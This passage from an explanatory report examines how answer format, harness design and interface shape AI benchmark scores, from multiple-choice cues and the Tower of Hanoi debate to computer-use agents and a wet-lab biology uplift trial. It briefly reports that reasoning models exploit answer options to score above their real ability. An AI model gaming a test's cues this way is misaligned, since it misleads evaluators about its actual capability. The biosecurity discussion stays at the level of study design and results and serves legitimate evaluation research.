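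Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a model can build a good harness for itself. If it can, the objection that human designers did part of the work would be much weaker. They used nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each model started from a nearly empty project and wrote a harness for ARC-AGI-3, including the format in which it would receive the frames. It then played five games, studied the records and revised its code twice. They repeated the process three times for each combination and tested every version on 20 public games that had not been used in the design.

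The results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, close to the 99.9% it scored on ARC Prize's official test with the Provider Adapter. Astra could therefore supply most of what the adapter gave it, at least on public games and with coding tools.

Revision was less successful. Over all 27 attempts, two rounds of changes raised scores by an average of 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the other 20, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. One GPT-5.6 Sol harness rose from 29.2 to 53.6 after the model changed how it managed memory and observations. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after the model replaced a continuous chain of replies with separate requests and limited notes, much the same handicap that OpenAI had found in the official harness. That change also cut the cost per game from $31 to $7.

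A low score in this experiment doesn't show by itself whether a model designs poor harnesses or plays badly in any harness, so the researchers also had some models play through harnesses that other models had built. Two weak players, Terra and Luna, did no better with Sol's harnesses, which suggests that their playing was the problem. Even Sol scored close to zero with harnesses built by Claude Sonnet, so poor design was holding Sonnet back.

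## How the form of the answer or action changes the score

A student who knows the answers to an exam but cannot hold a pencil will hand in a blank paper. Letting the student dictate the answers would solve this, unless the exam is meant to test handwriting. Similarly, an AI model may work out a solution and still fail because it has to write out thousands of steps without a mistake, or because it clicks just beside a button. The form of the response can also make a test easier, especially when the test lists the possible answers.

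### Choosing an answer and producing one

Suppose a test asks for 17 × 24 and offers 398, 408, 411 and 423. A student who works out only the last digit (7 × 4 = 28) can rule out two options and guess between the others. Without the options, the student has to do the whole multiplication.

Multiple-choice options sometimes reveal the answer even without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025).

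| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, but its options reveal more about which answer is correct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers, and a model can apparently learn to recognize them. Without special training to do this, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so an ordinary model may use these clues much less.

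Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*. The model sees only the question and answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics questions that software can grade reliably, and measured agreement with the software by

Scott's π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

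Answer matching had a π of 0.97, even with a very small model as the grader, while multiple choice had a π of 0.26. In a third method, the model judged each option separately as true or false. This gave nearly the same average accuracy as answer matching (about 50% against 52%), but its π was only 0.43, so it often gave credit for the wrong questions.

Answer matching works only if a question has one correct answer and makes sense without its options. When Chandak and colleagues removed unsuitable questions from two benchmarks, fewer than half the questions remained, and a larger share of them covered science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with vague answers.

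On the remaining questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, scores fell by more than 20 points without the answer options, and the best model got 60%. Guessing would account for about ten points of that model's fall, because a model that could produce 60% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 70%. A multiple-choice score above 70% suggests that the options also helped in some other way.

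In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured this excess, which they call *exploitation*, in 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because fixed rules checked the free answers and may have rejected correct ones written in an unexpected form. Picking the option closest to a calculated answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

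Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, so Raman and colleagues recommend separating the two steps. Using harder wrong answers did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

### Calculating the answer

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of answer on 670 problems in atmospheric science. The model either chose among four options or wrote a program that calculated the answer.

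| Model | With options | With options, chance-corrected | Calculated, within 5% | Calculated, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |

Allowing a larger margin of error barely helped, so few of the failures were near misses. Removing questions with faulty answer keys reduced the gap, but 12 to 27 points remained across the six models compared, after the correction for chance. Models often reached the same wrong number in both forms and, when given options, chose the nearest one, sometimes noting that their result was not listed.

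Having to write a program could itself be an auxiliary demand. To check this, Ran and colleagues had models answer another set of problems in either prose or code. For models that could program, scores in the two formats differed by about three points at most, so programming doesn't explain the gap for the stronger models.

### When the ranking changes

Answer options raise some models' scores more than others, so removing them can change which model ranks higher. In the table above, DeepSeek-V4-flash leads GPT-5.5 by eight points with options and trails it by about six without them. (The 670 problems come from only 67 templates, so the six-point difference is less certain than it looks.) Chandak and colleagues also found that several small commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose in the rankings when they had to produce answers, while some open-weight models fell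 sharply.

The same can happen on visual tests. A-OKVQA is a set of questions about photographs. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored about 20 points higher on it than the older LLaVA-1.5 with answer options (86.8% against 67.1%), but about three points lower without them (30.3% against 33.2%). The free-answer scores may be so low partly because some questions have several reasonable answers and the grader had only one to compare against.

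Changing the form of the answer doesn't always change the rankings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about the day's news with and without answer options. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average without them, but the best systems lost only 11 to 13 points and the weaker ones lost the most. Removing the options therefore widened the gap between strong and weak systems.

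### When a free answer scores higher, or a yes/no question does

Answer options can also make a model look worse. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that judged how urgently patients needed care. It got 14 cases right in free text but wrong when answering by letter, and one case the other way around. When answering by letter, it repeatedly chose B when the answer was C, one level of urgency away. Shuffling the options raised its accuracy to the free-text level, so its score with the original layout understated its ability.

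Asking for a longer answer can also hide an ability. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave Claude Opus 5 designs for steel beams and turbine discs, half of which were physically impossible because the load or speed was too high. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones when it was asked only whether each design was feasible. When it was asked for a full set of engineering results and a label of "solved" or "cannot solve", it marked 21 of the 40 impossible designs as solved. In 10 of those 21 replies, it also stated that the design exceeded its limit.

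A yes/no test would therefore correctly show that Opus 5 can recognize impossible designs, but an engineering program that reads only the label would accept about half of them. Yang and Wang recommend measuring the two separately because neither result predicts the other.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The largest public argument about response format concerned a children's puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first peg. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

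*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

The rule stays the same as discs are added, but the list of moves roughly doubles with each one. Ten discs take 1,023 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few discs, began to fail at about seven or eight, and solved almost none of the puzzles with more. Near the point of failure, they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in reasoning.

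In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test mostly measured the ability to produce long output. Models sometimes stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, and pointed out that even a tiny error rate per move makes a long list unlikely to be fully correct. The table applies both ideas, assuming 99.9% accuracy per move.

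| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The reply had serious weaknesses. An early version overestimated the number of tokens needed, and the corrected figures undercut its argument about limits. The models had up to 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 discs, but failed on lists of only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is a textbook example that models have probably seen many times, so writing it shows that they know the method but not that they can carry it out. Marcus called the reply an "error-ridden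 joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen agreed, according to The Decoder.

It was right, though, that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle. In that puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, which can't be done with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but noted that models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve.

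They also answered the argument about length. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise reports that no model used up its 30,000-token budget. The models therefore didn't fail because they actually ran out of tokens.

Small slips might explain some of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which is what a model with 99.3% accuracy per move would achieve. The same accuracy would solve only about 3% of nine-disc puzzles, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. Apple's team objected that R1 still failed when they turned off random word choice. That rules out bad luck in sampling, but a model can make slips even without randomness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than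 with ten, which is stronger evidence against a steady error rate, although it could be chance.

### Giving up or getting it wrong

A model that stops early fails for a different reason from one that makes an illegal move. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) separated the two in puzzles with up to 12 discs. They counted a failure as giving up if the model incorrectly responded that the task would exceed its token limit.

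| Model | Failures from giving up | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

Lawsen's explanation fits the first two models, which were also in Apple's study, fairly well, but it fits the last three badly. Giving up also doesn't prove that a model could have finished. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on solutions that contained no complaints about limits. On seven-disc puzzles, the rate of such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle in 30. Most of the attempts the model would have abandoned apparently still failed.

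Another way to shorten the output is to ask for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of a single reply was not the only problem. On the river puzzle, it handled long answers easily when the pattern was simple. It solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

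Splitting the task further and correcting mistakes gave a very different result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, or 1,048,575 moves. Each request covered a single move, and the system asked repeatedly until one answer was ahead of the others by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative and the votes are independent, then

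chance of choosing the wrong move = 1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ).

With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake at any one step is about one in 970,000, so we would expect roughly one mistake in the whole solution. A lead of four votes reduces the chance of any mistake in the whole solution to about 1%.

The researchers' software divided the work and counted the votes, so the result reflects the whole system's performance. The Decoder quotes the researcher Lawrence Chan asking why we should judge a language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools. Apple's team compared tool use to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration by hand, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

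Both positions make sense, but for measuring different abilities. Asking for all the moves is the right test of whether a model can follow a procedure for a thousand steps, because keeping track is part of that ability. Asking for a program is a better test of whether it knows the general method, and asking for single moves from unfamiliar positions is a better test of whether it can apply the method. Apple's experiment gives good evidence about the first ability in models from early 2025, but the paper's title and conclusions were about reasoning in general.

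### Clicking, selecting and giving commands

*Computer-use agents* operate software for people, and they can do so in several ways. To save a file using a screenshot, an agent has to find the Save button in the picture and click at the right coordinates. With an *accessibility tree*, it selects an entry such as "button, Save, enabled" from a structured list. With a direct command, it calls a function that saves the file without using the button.

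The accessibility tree was originally built so that screen readers could describe a window to blind users. *Tactile* (2026) argues that control by screenshot combines seeing the screen, choosing a target, clicking it and checking the result. A failed task doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that the effect of a click can depend on timing, window layout and which part of the program is active, whereas a command specifies the action exactly.

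We might therefore expect agents to do best with commands. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested this on a common set of tasks, providing commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to software.

| Way of acting | Tasks completed | Key steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen control only | 70.65% | 68.82% |
| Commands only | 53.23% | 59.78% |
| Both | 75.12% | 69.63% |

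Agents did worst with commands alone. One likely reason is that many programs offer commands for only some of their functions, so the commands did not cover everything the tasks required. An agent without a suitable command is stuck, while one that controls the screen can usually find a menu. As tasks became more difficult, though, the success rate fell by 23% with commands, compared with 39% with both methods and 55% with screen control. A long series of clicks, like a long list of Hanoi moves, gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and one command can replace several clicks.

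Having more ways to act didn't always help. Agents did worse on tasks of five to ten steps when they could use commands as well as the screen, perhaps because they also had to choose between the two.

The form of the input also affects how quickly an agent works. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared plain screenshots, screenshots with an accessibility tree, and screenshots with labels on the clickable items. The tree usually made tasks much slower because the computer had to generate it and the model had to process thousands of extra tokens at each step. The labels helped agents finish in fewer steps. A time limit could therefore favour plain screenshots, while a step limit could favour labels.

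A test's method should depend on the claim it is meant to support. If a company says its agent can operate ordinary office software, accurate clicking is part of the construct because much of that software has no complete set of commands, so replacing clicks with commands would be a modification. If the claim is that an agent can plan a refund or reconcile two accounts, and the agent will use commands in practice, clicking is an auxiliary demand and the test should leave it out.

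Accessibility trees fall between the two. An agent that uses one doesn't need to click precisely but still has to find its way through the program. *Tactile* warns that real applications often provide trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. If a button is missing from the tree, an agent that relies on the tree can't press it, and a blind person using a screen reader has the same problem. A test that uses only programs with well-made trees will overestimate how well such an agent works on programs with poor ones.

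## Written tests of physical and laboratory skill

Kitchens and laboratories have no accessibility tree, so anyone who turns a physical task into a written test has to list the objects and decide which actions are possible. The model then does not have to work these out itself, and the test leaves out the parts of the task that need eyes and hands. A model can therefore pass the written test without being able to do the task or help someone else do it.

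### A kitchen task in words and in a kitchen

Suppose a robot has to cook some chicken and make a salad. A written test could present the task like this:

```
Objects:  fridge (closed), chicken (raw, in fridge), lettuce (in fridge),
          knife (on counter), board (on counter), pan (on stove), sink
Commands: open, take, put, slice, wash, switch on, switch off, wait, serve
```

The model answers with a list of commands, such as "open fridge, take chicken, put chicken on board". A robot in a real kitchen gets no labels, and carrying out each command is harder than writing it.

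| Written command | What the robot has to deal with | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Take chicken | A shiny packet behind a milk carton, which it has to recognise and reach | Perception |
| Slice chicken | Soft, slippery meat that moves under the knife | Motor control |
| Wait | Meat that keeps cooking while the robot washes the lettuce | Timing |
| Wash board | A board that looks the same whether or not it still carries bacteria | Errors that nobody notices |

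A good cook can tell by touch when chicken is done. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. A written test can ask for the right temperature, but it can hardly ask how the meat should feel.

A written test can also make a task harder. A cook who sees juice on the cutting board is reminded to wash it, but a model that writes the whole plan in advance has to keep track of the board's condition without seeing it.

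How much a written version helps the model depends on its design. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) gives a model the complete map of a small grid world, with coordinates, and requires a full plan, so the model doesn't need to explore. A related test, BabyAI-Text, describes only what the agent can see from its position and requires one step at a time, so the model can correct itself as it goes.

*PLANET* (2025) describes ALFWorld, which links a written household task to a visual simulator. In the text version, the agent can use commands such as "open a cabinet". In the simulator, it must reach the cabinet through small movements such as "MoveAhead" and "RotateLeft". Agents that practised in text first did better in the simulator than agents trained only in the simulator, so the text version exercises part of the skill.

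The rest of the skill can still decide the result. If a plan is correct with probability *q*, and the robot carries out each of its *n* actions correctly with probability *s*, then

chance of success = *q* × *s*ⁿ,

assuming that every action matters and the robot never notices a mistake. With a perfect plan of 27 actions and 95% reliability per action, the robot succeeds only 25% of the time. If it notices each failed action and can try once more, its reliability per action rises to 99.75% and its chance of success to 93%. Noticing mistakes is therefore worth a great deal, and a test that ends when the plan is written doesn't measure it.

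### Running written plans in a simulator

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six language models for complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. The tasks took about 27 actions on average. The simulator tracks each object's location and condition and uses no pictures or robot arm, so it checks the plan but not perception or motor control.

It separates two kinds of failure. An *immediate failure* blocks the next action, as when the agent tries to pick something up with its hands full. A *latent failure* lets the plan continue. If the agent slices raw chicken and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board, every command works but the salad is unsafe. Someone who reads the plan one line at a time could easily miss the problem.

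The best model wrote only 17 plans out of 100 without errors. Lu and colleagues also had each model review its plan once using a checklist covering food safety, appliances, missing steps and the condition of objects.

| Model | Error-free plans | Plans with a latent failure | Error-free after review | Latent failure after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 32% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 56% | 35% | 14% |
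| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 29% | 44% | 16% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest error-free plans of the three models before the review and the most after it. With only 100 tasks, the differences between models are too small to rank them with confidence, but the 33-point improvement for Opus is large enough to be confident about. The models could evidently apply many of the rules they had broken, although the checklist also listed the kinds of mistake to look for.

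In one respect, the low scores probably understate how well these models could direct a robot. A robot that tries to pick up a knife with its hands full gets immediate feedback and can put something down, whereas the models had to foresee every such problem. The robot would get no such feedback about latent failures. In a real kitchen, it would also have to recognise raw chicken, which the simulator already identifies.

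To measure how carrying out a plan affects the score, a researcher would give the same planner the same tasks in text, in a simulator and on a robot. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) used all three settings, but with different tasks and a different list of actions in each. A difference in scores between settings could therefore come from the tasks as much as from the physical world.

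### Finding the way without looking

A test inside a simulator, like a picture question, can fail to measure perception because a model may not need the visual input to succeed. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained versions of earlier navigation and question-answering systems with the visual input replaced by zeros, and other versions with the language input replaced by zeros. The table shows results in buildings that the systems had not seen in training.

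| Task | Measure | Full system | No vision | No language | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room: follow written directions through a real home | Reached the target | 19.6% | 22.1% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| THOR-Nav: find a fridge, bin or microwave | Reached the target | 18.1% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| EQA: answer questions about a house | Correct | 64.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| IQUAD: answer questions about a room | Correct | 88.3% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 41.7% |

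In Room-to-Room, the system did slightly better without vision. It still received the directions, its previous move and a list of available moves, which indicated when a wall was in front of it. Routes also followed patterns, such as rarely turning left straight after turning right.

This doesn't prove that the task needs no vision, because training in these runs had kept the system on the correct route whatever move it chose. When Thomason and colleagues let it follow its own moves during training, the full system reached 21.8% of targets and the version without vision reached 13.9%. The comparison with a no-vision baseline therefore depends on how well the full system has learned to use visual input.

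The question-answering results have a clearer explanation. In embodied question answering (EQA), an agent moves through a simulated house to find an answer, such as the colour of a bathtub. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found that half the answers to the bathtub question were grey, and that only two validation questions and six test questions did not appear in training. A system could therefore memorise the usual answer to each question without entering the house. IQUAD's designers had randomised its rooms, and without vision the system did no better than chance.

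OpenEQA, from 2024, has 1,636 questions about more than 180 indoor environments. A language model marks the free-text answers from 1 to 5, and researchers convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100 (*Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering*, 2025). An answer marked 3 would earn 50, so a model can earn points with sensible guesses about where people keep things. It is therefore more useful to compare a model's score with that of a language model that sees only the question, which *EfficientEQA* (2024) calls a "blind LLM", than with zero.

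*Beyond the Destination* (2025) sets out a fuller series of comparisons for its benchmark, covering blind models, models that read captions, models that see images, agents that explore, and people. The captions describe frames from the correct route, and the program that writes them is given the question. The model reading them therefore doesn't have to find the right room or decide what to look at. If it beats an exploring agent, the cause may be the agent's poor exploration rather than poor vision.

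### What a virology test asks

The same problem matters more for laboratory skill, because companies and governments use written biology tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the best known, covers how to fix problems in virology experiments and excludes explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

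Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that the test-taker sees between four and ten statements and has to identify all the correct ones. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 77% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 21% of the time. This strict format is one reason why the experts' score of 21.1% on the text questions need not mean that they know little virology.

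That figure, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), covers only the 107 questions without images. The other 172 of the test's 279 questions (62%) require images, so a text-only score leaves out the questions closest to what a laboratory worker has to judge by eye.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, then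 up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

Participants worked alone on five tasks. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers counted dropouts as not completing the tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
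|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
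| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

(For every individual task except cell culture, the success rates follow from the reported differences and ratios.)

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

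With so few successes, the trial's finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't show that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that effect would need roughly 300 people in each group.

The result does count against large effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. That difference of 15 percentage points is above the upper end of the result's 95% interval, which is 6.9 points.

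### Why the two results can differ

The results of the virology test and the trial are compatible. The test compares a model's knowledge with that of experts, while the trial compares what novices achieve with a model's help with what other novices achieve. A model could outscore most virologists on the written test while its user fails because of an unsteady hand.

In the trial, unlike the written test, a person uses the model to produce the result, and the result is physical. Zhang and colleagues introduced only the first of these differences. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve in writing or code, with or without AI, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison.

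| | Written or computer work | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | o3 beat 94% of virologists on the VCT | Not tested in these studies |
| Novices with a model | 4.16 times as accurate as novices without one | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |

Both studies of novices used models of roughly the same generation, so the much smaller benefit in the laboratory suggests that physical work accounts for a good part of the gap. But the tasks and participants also differed, and only ten people took the written tests that did not involve programming. A low starting score can also make a ratio look dramatic, since going from 5% to 21% is a fourfold improvement. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore wouldn't show how much physical work reduces the benefit.

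In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models. The laboratory trial shows how this might happen. Experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. About 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture could show a model things that a beginner can't describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements.

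The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of tacit knowledge, the obvious explanation, caused the failures. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard.

Bad advice explains more of the failures than the first analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a study in which researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the cloning task, which begins with choosing materials, a step done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for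 extra materials along with the correct ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 finished the task, which had made laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

By the new count, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with a success rate of 21% under the old count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a failure on a physical task can begin with a mistake that a written test could have caught.

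The mistake also had a large effect on the main result. Only 12 people in the AI group completed the cloning task, so at most 12 could complete all three core tasks, however much the models helped with the other two.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, so its results are weak evidence about models from late 2026. But the reanalysis isn't a new trial, and a beginner may not be able to carry out even correct advice.

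Improved written tests could close part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. Using raw data restores some of the difficulty of perceiving results, but the test still doesn't require handling a sample.

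### Using the evidence in a safety decision

A low score on a written test can be reassuring because a model that knows less than experts is unlikely to give a novice expert help, provided the testers made a serious effort to bring out its best performance. METR notes that companies relied on this argument until models began to beat experts on most biology tests. The argument no longer applies when a model scores high, but a high score doesn't show that a novice with the model could complete the work.

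A trial can test that more directly, for particular people, models and tasks. When the possible harm is very large, the upper limit of the estimated effect matters more than the best estimate. After this trial, a company could reasonably argue that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. But the trial does not show that the models gave no help, and it cannot show that they would give little help to a team of trained biologists, because it did not include any.

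It is also unclear whether a trial overstates or understates the danger outside the laboratory. Participants might have done better with more practice using AI, or with software built to guide them. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, and the organisers had split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

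Benchmarks also produce results sooner than trials. Testers can run a benchmark on a new model before its release, whereas this trial took a team of four more than a year to organise and carry out. In METR's article, one of the researchers proposes using benchmarks for each release and running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. That works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

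## Designs and statistics for separating ability from interface

Researchers need to decide what a result is meant to show before choosing the test's interface. They need different interfaces to answer similar questions, such as whether the model can infer a rule, whether it can infer the rule from a picture, and whether the product will do this for its users.

| Claim | Suitable interface | What would undermine the result |
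|---|---|---|
| The model can infer the rule | One that the model reads reliably and that doesn't give the rule away, or several such interfaces | Misread input, or a description that does part of the reasoning |
| The model can infer the rule from a picture | The original pictures, without captions | Questions that a model can answer without the picture |
| The product will do it for its users | The product itself, with its usual tools, memory and settings | A research harness that keeps more or less information than the product |

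GPT-4's score of 85 on Lott's verbal puzzles supports at most the first claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating which people, tasks, settings and AI systems a finding should apply to, and treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. The paper covers trials of people using AI, but its advice also suits tests of models alone.

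### Every model, every item, every format

In a *crossed design*, every model answers every item in every format. Suppose two models take the same puzzles as text and as images.

| | Text | Images | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |
| Format's average | 75 | 57.5 | 66.25 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + format effect + interaction.

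Model A's average is 1.25 points below the overall average and model B's is 1.25 above, so the model effects are ±1.25. The format effects are +8.75 for text and −8.75 for images. Adding the effects for model A and text to the overall average gives 66.25 − 1.25 + 8.75 = 73.75. Model A scored 80 on text, and the remaining 6.25 points are the *interaction*, the part of a score that depends on the combination of model and format. The interaction is also +6.25 for model B on images, and −6.25 in the other two cells.

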